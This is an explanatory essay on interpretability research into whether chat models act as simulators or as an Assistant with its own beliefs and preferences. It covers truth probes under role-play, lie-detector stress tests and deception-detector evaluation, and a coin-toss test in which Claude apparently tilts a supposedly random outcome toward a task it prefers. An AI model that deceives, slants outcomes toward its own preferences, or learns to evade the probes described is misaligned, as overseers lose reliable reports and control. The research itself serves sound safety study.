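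Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive method of character training raised them by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave much more widely, raised the scores of some unrelated falsehoods by 0.28. So further training can change what the network represents as true, but ordinary role-play changes it very little. Role-play still had some effect, since prompting the model to play someone lowered the scores of that person's mistaken beliefs less than those of false statements in general.

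The probe read statements that the researchers had supplied. For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead collected 8,916 answers that three models had written, as the Assistant and as characters such as a medieval physician and a flat-earther. They then placed every answer, true or false, after the same character's prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the prompt.

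Many existing probes did badly on this test. One ranked a true answer above a false one 90% of the time when the prompts differed, but only 33% of the time when they were the same. Further tests suggested that many probes were partly detecting whether an answer followed instructions, or how likely the answer was. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions called for a false answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, it ranked the answers correctly 98% of the time, whichever prompts came first.

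The truth is therefore still present in the activations when the model plays someone who denies it. But that isn't enough to show that the Assistant is pretending, because a simulator writing a medieval physician might also represent how disease really works, separately from what the physician thinks. The researchers left out questions that the Assistant answered wrongly, so what the Assistant believes always matched what is true. Questions on which the Assistant is consistently mistaken would separate the two. Running the same test on a base model as it continues a story about the physician would show whether this knowledge depends on having an Assistant.

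Evidence also suggests that role-play can change what a probe finds. Lampinen, Li and colleagues replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). In one script, the model makes grand claims about the spiritual power of chakras. By the end, the probe scored false answers about the topic as more factual than true ones, while its scores for general science questions barely changed. In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. The scores changed much less after a science-fiction story.

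Lampinen and colleagues interpret these shifts as role-play rather than changes of belief. If they are right, what the probe measures depends partly on the role the model is playing. That fits a simulator better than an Assistant with a fixed view of the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, but they used single questions about plain facts, while Gemma's scores shifted over several turns. Running the newer probe on the chakra conversation would show whether the truth could no longer be read from the activations or the older probe had stopped tracking it.

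Even a perfect probe might not show what the model is doing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model in a fictional scenario could be knowingly playing a role, writing fiction or treating the scenario as real. A model playing a role may, like an actor, say false things without trying to deceive anyone, so a probe would have no deceptive intent to find.

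### Continuing a raw document

Post-training mostly concerns what the Assistant writes in its own turn, so text outside that turn may show more of the original predictor. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that open a user's turn. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued the text as if the request were part of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that stores code. It added closing brackets and a programming language's version number.

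Something similar can happen inside a chat. When a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 continued a Python program in which that placeholder might have appeared. The model seems to have stopped responding as the Assistant because the text looked more like code than conversation.

Marks and colleagues say that, in their experience, chat models' continuations of raw text look very similar to base models'. They take this as evidence against the network having strong goals of its own, because such goals should show up outside chats too. But the similarity is a general impression based on examples. A continuation can look like a base model's even if the probabilities behind it have changed, and chat models predict plain transcripts of human behaviour less well than their base models do.

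### The coin that favours Claude

The same researchers found a clear exception when they wrote a user's message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and stopped at the words "it came up". Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, which is among Claude Sonnet 4.5's most preferred tasks, and tails meant a harmful task that is among its least preferred. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, so heads had a probability of about 99% when counting only those two words.

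To check that Claude didn't simply favour the word "heads", the researchers paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones. They tested every pair twice, once with the preferred task assigned to heads and once to tails, giving 50 versions. Claude generally favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. Its base model usually stayed close to 50%, as a good predictor of coin tosses should.

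This result is part of why Marks and colleagues doubt that a chat model is purely a predictor. They offer three explanations for it. The network itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. It may have learned to expect stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits may have become more likely in every character the model produces, including the user. They call this last possibility persona leakage, and if it is correct, the model could still be a simulator.

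A simpler explanation may be that post-training made harmful requests less likely in any text. Claude would then avoid the outcome that leads to one, even without a general preference about what happens next. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one that Claude likes and one it finds tedious, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The message also began with the label Anthropic uses for a user's turn, so Claude may have been predicting how conversations with Claude usually go. A researcher could remove that cue by writing the scene as a story in which Holmes tosses a coin to choose between two cases, a puzzle Claude would enjoy and a dull search through ledgers. Holmes should get the puzzle about half the time if the effect depends on the chat format, and more often if the Assistant's preferences affect every character.
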